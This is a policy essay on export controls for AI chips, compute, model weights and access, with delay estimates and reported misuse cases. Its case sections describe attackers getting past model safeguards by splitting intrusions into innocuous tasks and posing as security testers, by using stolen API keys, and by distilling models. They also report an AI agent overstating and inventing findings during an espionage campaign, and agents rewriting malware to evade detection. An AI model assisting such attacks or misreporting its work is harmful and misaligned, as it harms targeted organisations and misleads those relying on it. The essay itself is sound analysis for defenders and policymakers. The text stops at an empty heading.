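# Restricting Access to AI Chips, Computing Power and Frontier Models for National Security

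## What can be restricted, and under which laws

Governments and AI developers restrict access to advanced chips, computing power and AI models to keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile states and criminals. Those capabilities include hacking, helping to design pathogens, and doing military and intelligence work. The restrictions limit who can buy the best chips or rent time on them, who can hold a copy of a leading model, and who can use a model that someone else runs.

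The United States has imposed the most extensive restrictions, mainly targeting China. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, dates the first US controls on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019 and the first on AI chips to 2022, with tighter versions in each of the next three years. Such measures usually delay a capable state rather than exclude it permanently. Egan reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months as methods improve, so many more companies will be able to build today's most advanced models in a few years. The value of a restriction depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

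### From chip to running service

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, and researchers often express the computing power of other chips in "H100-equivalents". A data center operator connects thousands of these chips with fast links to form a cluster, which works on one job as a single machine.

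A developer carries out a training run on the cluster. The chips process vast amounts of text and other data, and the training program keeps adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts the data well. Further training gets the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who loads that file onto suitable chips can run the model. A model that is among the most capable at the time is called a frontier model. Most people use such models only as an online service, sending requests and getting answers back while the weights stay on the provider's machines.

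Training and running both take computing power, or "compute", but in very different amounts. A common rule of thumb counts single arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{run}} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and the second formula gives the computation needed for each token that the finished model reads or writes. Running the model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, because the program must also work backwards through the model to find how to change each weight.

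Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, smaller than today's frontier models, on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100, at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 475 years to do this, and 10,000 of them would take two and a half weeks. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or half a second of computation on one H100. At one byte per weight, the model file is 100 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

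Training a model therefore needs a cluster, while running a single copy needs a couple of chips. But the developer trains the model only once. After 30 billion answers of that length, running the model has used as much compute as training it did, and a popular service could produce that many within weeks. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that, generally, a training run takes far more compute than any single use of the model, yet most AI compute goes into use because models are used so much.

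A shortage of chips hinders anyone who wants to train a frontier model or run one on a large scale, for example as thousands of copies that search the world's software for flaws. It has little effect on someone who already has the weights and wants to run only one copy.

### Four things to withhold

There are four points along this chain at which a government or a company can say no.

A government can withhold **chips**. A chip is easier to restrict because it is a physical object that only one party can have at a time. After the sale, though, the seller has little control over where it goes.

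A government can withhold **rented compute**. Developers can train models without owning a cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A company that cannot buy chips can likewise try to rent them abroad. Rental has one advantage for a government restricting access, because the provider keeps the hardware and can end the contract.

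Restrictions can cover a model's **weights**, but a mistake can't be undone. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and no one can recall the copy. Copies of an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download, can't be recalled either.

It can also withhold **use of a running model**. This is the easiest of the four restrictions to reverse, because a provider can refuse or close an account at any time. It can also be circumvented. Someone with access can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Egan says this can yield a comparable model with a fraction of the compute.

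Closing one of these routes makes it more important to control the others. A chip ban matters less to a company that can rent computing power, and even perfect controls on cloud access do less good if the model weights can be downloaded from the internet.

### Why chips came first

Most policy so far has targeted hardware. The standard explanation comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, who name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

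Compute is *detectable*, because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power. It is *excludable*, because a supplier can keep a chip from a customer, whereas data and algorithms spread as easily as any other information. It is *quantifiable*, because one can count chips and operations per second. Its supply is *concentrated*, so a regulator has to deal with very few companies.

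The paper also rates a trained model on the same properties, as low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on concentration. On this view, it makes sense to intervene early in the chain, before there is a model file to guard.

These grades are judgments, and the paper acknowledges that its focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, tilts the analysis towards compute. The US chip controls of October 2022 came sixteen months before the paper, which credits Tim Hwang with an early statement of the idea in 2018. The paper contributed a clear argument that others could test.

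Parts of this argument look weaker on inspection. Detectability is a matter of degree. The paper notes that most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware, so a satellite picture of a big building with a big power line does not show what the computers inside are used for. Quantifiability lets lawmakers write a number into a rule, as the European Union did when its AI Act put extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

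Concentration is the easiest of the four to check against current numbers, and for the most part it holds up.

**Design.** Nvidia shipped about 65% of the AI computing power that the main chip designers delivered in the last quarter of 2025, and Google about 22%, according to the data graphics site Voronoi. Sastry and colleagues had put Nvidia's share above 90%, but they counted only data center GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell. If only those two companies are counted in the newer data, Nvidia still has about 93%. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from including chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

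**Fabrication.** Nvidia does not make its chips. It depends on TSMC of Taiwan, which had 75% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6% and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, 5%. This covers chips of every kind, including cheap ones, and TSMC's share of the most advanced work is probably higher. (Sastry and colleagues cite roughly 90% for the finer manufacturing processes, but that figure is from 2020.)

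**Lithography.** TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Sastry and colleagues identify ASML of the Netherlands as the only manufacturer of these machines and note that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also mention a view that chipmakers could use other methods, but considerably less efficiently.

**Memory.** AI chips need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, known as high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix (50%), Samsung (33%) and the American company Micron (18%) held practically the whole market for it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Their dominance may not last, as the Chinese manufacturer CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the broader market for working memory in a year.

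**Data centers.** Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. The rental market is also concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of spending on all cloud infrastructure, including non-AI uses.

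**Developers.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and recommendation systems. Rules that bind only a few labs would therefore leave out more than half of the hardware, including plenty of machines that could run a stolen model.

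Another problem is that several chokepoints in the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, where American law does not ordinarily apply.

### The American legal tools

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its primary authority over "dual-use" exports, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

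The regulations work mostly through licenses. Whether a transaction needs one depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. An exporter applies, and BIS approves the transaction, refuses it or attaches conditions. Anyone who willfully exports without a required license faces up to 20 years in prison.

BIS keeps a numbered list of controlled items. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Performance thresholds determine which products fall under each entry.

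BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most important here is **country group D:5**, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because an address is easy to change, BIS extended its chip rules in October 2023 to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country, wherever they operate. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese under these rules.

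The **Entity List** restricts exports to specific foreign companies, institutes and people. An exporter needs a license to send them items that it could often ship without one to other buyers in the same country, and BIS commonly denies it. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, has been on the list since 2019. Because the list works by name, a front company can keep buying until someone links it to its listed owner.

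Under the **foreign direct product rule**, a product made entirely abroad still needs a US license if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. Different versions of the rule apply to different products, destinations and listed companies. Advanced chip factories nearly everywhere, including TSMC's in Taiwan, use American tools. When BIS applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying it. Because advanced chipmaking depends on a few tools, a rule about those tools can govern the output of factories on another continent. The rule also gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American tools, and Egan warns that relying heavily on restrictions may alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains.

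These rules apply generally, but BIS can also send a single company an **"is-informed" letter**, telling it that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect without the slow process of publishing a regulation, but it is confidential, so competitors, customers and the public may not know what the government has ordered or why. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

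Export law was developed for things that cross a border, so it fits some of the four things one might withhold better than others. It applies easily to chips but less easily to rented compute, because the customer abroad receives no chip. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A regulator who wants to limit it therefore has to restrict something related that does count as an export, such as the chips that go into a foreign data center.

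Model weights are probably "technology" legally. If so, giving them to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export", which matters to labs with many foreign employees. But BIS has no control number specifically for weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. The regulations also exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely, which seems to exclude open-weight models from control.

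Restrictions on the use of a running model have the weakest legal basis, because the user receives only the model's answers. It was unclear whether this counted as an export when the Commerce Department sent a June 2026 letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter unprecedented.

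## Which attackers a restriction can hold back

An attacker who wants an AI capability, such as finding flaws in other people's software, can get it in four ways, and each restriction blocks only some of them.

The easiest way for an attacker to use a frontier model is through an account with a commercial provider. The attacker's requests arrive alongside those of ordinary customers, and the provider can stop them only with identity checks and with safeguards that make the model refuse harmful work or alert the provider. Attackers get past the checks by using false identities or stolen API keys (the codes that let a paying customer's software use the model), or by buying from resellers who pass their requests along. They get around the safeguards mostly by disguising what the work is for.

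An attacker can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no provider sees the requests and there is no account to close. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that open-weight models either have no safeguards against misuse or have ones that users can easily remove.

A closed model can still leak if someone steals its weights or distills it. An attacker can also train its own model, but doing so at the frontier takes so much computing power that very few could manage it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of frontier computing power, most of it American.

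Chip controls and limits on rented compute mainly restrict the training of AI models, but most of the attacks that AI companies and governments have described so far did not involve training a model.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case is from September 2025, when Anthropic found a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. A coding agent is a program in which a model writes code and runs commands by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

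The group built software that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defenses. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as going from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did most of the rest. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

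Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group targeted about thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were public information, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

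These figures need some caution because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it based the 80 to 90 percent on the pace and volume of requests. That percentage measures how much of the work the model did, not how much the attackers gained. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the campaign as a turning point, but they also suspect that the need to raise money influences some of what AI developers announce about the dangers of their models.

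Even a total ban on chip sales to China would not have affected this campaign, because the attackers used a commercial service whose provider supplied the computing power. Only a restriction on use could have stopped it. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, but by then the group had broken into several targets.

### State hackers in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It presents them as the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

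The most serious state case involves a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and rewrote any that was detected until it no longer was. When defenders learn to detect a tool, they gain time while the attackers build a new one, and automation shortens that time.

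A second espionage operation, GTG-10007, involved Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organizations and had Claude search security products around the clock for unknown flaws, which turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. Anthropic says some of the material they collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name an agency behind them.

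The evidence on North Korea and Iran comes mostly from Google, which monitors misuse of its Gemini model and describes more modest uses. One North Korean group consulted Gemini several days a week for technical help when it got stuck, according to the security news site CyberScoop. An Iranian government group, APT42, used AI to look up official email addresses and research possible business partners for a believable cover story, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. By May 2026 Google had also seen groups linked to China and North Korea use AI to research software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

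All of these groups used a commercial model at least some of the time. A group that Google calls UNC6508, which appears to have Chinese backing, instead broke into its targets' cloud accounts and ran an open-weight model there, the technology site Gizmodo reports. Its targets included American medical and military research institutions. Account bans can't stop a group like this because it has no account with an AI developer, and chip controls can't stop it because it uses its victims' chips.

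By November 2026 Google had found what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that studied newly published security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and attacked machines automatically. Google did not say that a state was responsible. The system used both frontier models and models on the attackers' own machines, so losing access to one kind would not necessarily have disabled it. But reliability is still a problem for attackers. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and most did not work.

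### Criminals, stolen keys and cheap models

Small groups can now do things that used to take a team. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. How well users organize AI agents to work together matters more.

Identity checks when an account is opened do little to stop an attacker who uses a stolen API key, because the key's real owner passed them. The stolen key gives the attacker free computing power and makes the traffic look as if it came from the owner. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, which were mostly political parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe. According to Anthropic, the activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Criminals connected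 to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

Bans may not last long either. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to American models, but the operators were back within days.

Restricting use seems to work better for the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt at distillation. It had kept Mythos from the general public and given Fable stronger safeguards against hacking. A group of Russian-speaking criminals tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. A company can only report the misuse it notices, so other attackers may have succeeded. Safeguards can also help without shutting someone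 out completely. A researcher working on dangerous changes to bird flu viruses ended up using two of Anthropic's weaker models because the stronger ones blocked the work, and Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributes the rise to attackers combining freely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models or with access from illegal resellers. The FBI found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using one of these programs, Artex. The NCSC saw no attacks that exploited new kinds of weakness, and it thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The programs also generate a lot of conspicuous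 activity, so defenders can easily detect them for now.

Lawfare, an online journal on law and security, makes a similar point about a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them work out the details. Those models are no longer at the frontier, and the journal argues that the hacker could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on local hardware. If so, it is too late to keep routine hacking ability from criminals, but restrictions can still matter for abilities that only the best closed models have.

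### Who can use which route

In the table, "seen" means that Anthropic, Google or the NCSC has described a case. The other entries are judgments based on each actor's computing power, spies and technical skill. "Managed access" means that a developer limits a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to vetted users.

| Actor | Commercial account | Open-weight model | Stolen or distilled copy | Own frontier model |
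|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's state services | Seen (GTG-1002) | Seen (UNC6508) | Feasible; Chinese AI companies already distill | Feasible, with a delay |
| Russia | Seen (GTG-20006) | Available | Feasible through theft | Too little compute |
| Iran | Seen (APT42) | Available | Possible through theft | Too little compute |
| North Korea | Seen (technical help, research on flaws) | Available | Possible through theft | Too little compute |
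| Criminal groups | Seen, often with stolen keys | Seen | Difficult | Out of reach |
| **Restriction that applies** | Identity checks, account bans, managed access | None after release, though compute limits hinder use on a large scale | Security for weights, detection of bulk copying | Chip controls, limits on rented compute |

Russia, Iran and North Korea fall between China and the criminals. They have professional spies but not enough chips to train a frontier model. Stealing one would help them more than a few extra shipments of chips, because running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Securing model weights probably does more to hold these countries back than chip controls do.

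### Delaying a state, denying a small group

China has its own data centers, AI developers and chipmakers. If it can't buy enough advanced chips, the government can give one project a larger share of the chips already in the country, let training run longer or use more of the slower domestic chips. These options take time and money, but they can still produce a model. Matching any given model also gets cheaper as methods improve. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models with hacking abilities like those of the leading American models of spring 2026 or will have them in slightly under a year.

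A chip shortage also limits how many copies of an AI model China can run at once, which matters more in a campaign against thousands of targets than against a few carefully chosen ones.

A small group, by contrast, can't train a frontier model however long it waits, so it depends on someone else to supply one. If every provider with a sufficiently capable model keeps the group out, and nobody leaks the weights, the restriction denies the group the capability rather than just delaying it. But every provider has to cooperate. When the Chinese developer Zhipu was trying to distill hacking skills from American models, it gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another company's best model because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards.

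Restricting access stops working against small groups once someone publishes an open-weight model that is good enough for their attacks, because they can all download it. This may already be happening for some intrusions. In a British and American government test in July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so the United States has little say over when such a model appears. Chip controls might affect criminals indirectly, by slowing the Chinese developers whose models they download.

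Hardware requirements give defenders a little more protection. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, holding the model in memory would take at least 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which is more than most criminals own. But they can rent the chips, pay a company that hosts the model, or use a smaller model that is good enough for the job.

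## Estimating how much time a restriction buys

A chip shortage delays a rival until the computing power needed to train the model it wants falls to what its chips can supply, and training costs fall quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that sorts photographs into categories. Training one to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

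Costs fall because chips do more computation per dollar and because better methods need less computation for the same result. Pilz and colleagues write the performance *p* that an investment of *i* dollars can buy as

$$p = f_a\left(f_h(i)\right)$$

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two consequences. Under the **access effect**, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Under the **performance effect**, a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead while others catch up with where they used to be.

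Suppose AI models become able to find unknown flaws in web browsers. The largest developer builds such a model first, a mid-sized company builds one some time later, and eventually an individual with a small budget can too. By then the largest developer has a much better model, which it could use to find and fix the flaws that the weaker models can exploit.

This advantage has limits. If better models stop being more useful for a task, the others catch up with the leaders. Some fields may also favor the attacker, however far ahead the leaders are. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

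In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models at any given time and restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Training the most advanced models continues to require enormous clusters, so governments can track who is able to do it. A fixed capability needs less hardware every year, so a government trying to contain it has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

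She therefore rejects trying to contain such capabilities indefinitely but supports modest delays if people use the time to prepare. She admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together.

### A formula for the delay

A short calculation gives a rough length for the delay when an actor has to train its own model. Suppose the first developer used an amount of compute *C* to reach a capability, and the actor has only *C*/*k*. Each year, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *g*, and the actor's own compute grows by a factor of *h*. After *t* years the actor needs *C*/*g*ᵗ and has *Ch*ᵗ/*k*. It can train the model once these are equal:

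$$\frac{C}{g^{t}} = \frac{C\,h^{t}}{k} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g + \ln h}$$

Suppose an actor has a tenth of the original compute (*k* = 10), the compute needed falls to a third each year (*g* = 3), and the actor's own compute doubles each year (*h* = 2). The delay is then 2.30/1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

If a new export rule halves the actor's compute, *k* becomes 20 and the delay becomes about 20 months, so the rule adds less than five months. Each further halving adds the same amount, because the delay grows with the logarithm of *k*. To double the original delay, a government would have to cut the actor to a hundredth of the compute that the first developer used.

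Slowing the growth of the actor's compute lengthens the delay more. If growth stopped altogether (*h* = 1), the delay would be 25 months, a gain of ten months. No government could achieve this against a country that makes its own chips, but this result suggests that cutting off a steady supply is more effective than a one-time reduction.

Growth rates also affect how far behind the actor will be in later years. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the leaders kept up that pace while the actor's compute only doubled each year, *k* would grow 2.5-fold a year. With *g* = 3, the delay for newly developed capabilities would lengthen by about six months every year.

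The formula leaves out some things that would lengthen the delay. It assumes that the actor has the data and engineers it needs, learns of every improvement immediately, and can put all its compute into one training run. It also omits the time the run takes, which could add about three months.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The least certain number in the formula is *g*. Research on models released between 2012 and 2023 gives a value of about 3, and is also the source of Egan's figure of a halving every eight months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and gets about 3.5. If *g* is about 3, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

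But the older research mainly covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress came from post-training, which includes teaching models to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to count both and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could halt AI development, has a higher estimate specifically for catching up. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the smallest amount of compute that had reached each level of ability among models from 2023 to 2025. That amount fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year, or 60-fold using a weighted average. The forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

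The table shows the delay for each of these values, with *k* = 10 and *h* = 2 as before.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Where the value comes from | Delay | Added by halving the actor's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of the Epoch AI and MIRI ranges | 20 months | 6.0 months |
| 3× | Research on 2012–2023 models | 15 months | 4.6 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 9 months | 2.8 months |
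| 20× | MIRI's forecast | 7 months | 2.3 months |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 6 months | 1.8 months |
| 200× | High end of MIRI's range | 5 months | 1.4 months |

When *g* rises 25-fold, from 2 to 50, the delay changes only by a factor of a little over three. An estimate of six months to two years is therefore fairly safe for an actor with a tenth of the compute, as long as it has to train the model itself. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This fits the faster rates, although Chinese developers have also had other ways to catch up.

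Progress can also come in jumps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimates that OpenAI's o1, the first model of this kind, took perhaps 4 × 10²⁵, though it calls that number speculative. DeepSeek followed only months later, whereas a tenfold saving would take about two years if the compute needed fell by a steady factor of three each year.

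Estimates of *g* differ so much because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, which often leaves researchers fitting a trend to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless comparison could produce an apparent improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a single year. Epoch AI concedes that one of its earlier estimates may be up to nine times too high because it treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time.

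Actors with little compute may also benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

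If this pattern holds, keeping an actor's training runs small also keeps it from getting the full benefit of published ideas, and chip limits delay it for longer than the table suggests. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI thinks that better training data also explains much of the progress, and a small developer can get good data by distilling a stronger model.

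Any of these rates could change. AI systems that do AI research could make *g* larger, but the companies with the most chips can run the most of these systems. Whether a larger *g* shortened a rival's delay would depend on how quickly the improvements leaked out.

### The shortest route sets the delay

Most attackers don't need to train a frontier model, so the formula gives only one of several possible delays. The delay that counts is the shortest:

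$$T = \min\left(T_{\text{train}},\; T_{\text{distill}},\; T_{\text{open}},\; T_{\text{theft}},\; T_{\text{account}}\right)$$

The terms stand for training a model, distilling one, downloading an open one, stealing one and getting an account with a provider.

Distillation shortens the delay by reducing the compute an actor needs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes, without much confidence, that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can use distillation to make it go several times further, though probably not ten times. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, *k* falls from 10 to 3.3 and the 15 months in the first example become eight. Savings can be much greater for a narrow skill, which is a security concern because an attacker may want only one. On one mathematics test, distilled models needed several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute.

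An open release can shorten the delay further. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Anyone who can run such a model waits about four months for that level of general ability, even if training one would have taken 15 months. Halving the available chips, from *k* = 10 to *k* = 20, adds no delay for that person unless it also slows the developer of the open model.

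Theft of a model's weights can end the delay from a restriction at any time. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a model is gone.

Even a small chance of a leak makes stricter chip limits less valuable. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone steals or releases the model, the expected delay in the first example falls from 15 months to about 11. Halving the actor's compute then adds only about two months, instead of almost five, because there is a good chance that the model will have leaked before the extra months begin. The 5% is illustrative, but the same calculation works for any estimate of the risk, and it shows why chip controls and security for model weights are worth more together.

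### How much of the delay defenders can use

Defenders do not automatically get the whole delay. If they receive access *D* months after the first developer reaches a capability, their window is

$$W = T - D$$

If a restriction delays attackers by four months, defenders who wait two months for access get a two-month head start, in which they need to learn to use the model and then write and install fixes. If they have to wait all four months, they start learning to use it at the same time as the attackers.

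How much time is enough depends on the threat. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) considers Anthropic's Mythos model a fairly easy case. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks had private access and could repair their own software, and they may have needed only a few weeks. Developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment against a pathogen takes far longer. A four-month delay could therefore be useful against hacking but nearly useless against biological weapons, unless preparations had begun earlier.

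A developer may also be slow to notice what its model can do. Mythos's hacking ability emerged from training in software engineering, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect dangerous biological abilities to emerge in a similar way in models built for research. Each month that such an ability goes unnoticed leaves defenders one month less to prepare.

Forecasting can also add time by giving defenders earlier warning. In Toner's account, the buffer starts when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it. Her example is an OpenAI safety report that described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She took this as a sign that the time to prepare had already begun. Three months' earlier warning gives defenders about as much extra time as halving a rival's compute does at Epoch AI's best guess for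 *g*, and they get it even if the model later leaks.

### Limiting the number of copies

Compute limits also slow down an attacker who already has a model. An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can process about 2,000 tokens a second with the hypothetical model of 100 billion weights. If searching one program for exploitable flaws takes 100 million tokens, one chip would need 14 hours to do it. A criminal group with 16 H100s would need about a year to search 10,000 programs, while a defender with 5,800 could do it in a day. Both would be slower in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, but the defender would keep the same advantage.

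Pilz and colleagues make a similar argument about leaders whose models have stopped improving. Even if everyone's model is equally good, whoever has more chips can run more copies. This gives the largest developers a large advantage. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough compute to run tens of millions of AI workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. But most of this compute serves paying customers, so it protects other people's software only if someone pays for that work.

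The limit hardly protects a single chosen target, since the group with 16 chips could search any one program in under an hour if it could split the job evenly.

The limit also loosens as running a model gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. If the criminals rented their chips and kept the same budget, their year-long search would take five to ten weeks if they started it a year later. If they owned the 16 chips and bought no more, only better methods would speed up the search. *The Price of Progress* estimates that gain at about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, so the search would still take four months. Attackers who run models on their victims' machines, as UNC6508 did, can avoid the limit entirely.

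### When small models are dangerous

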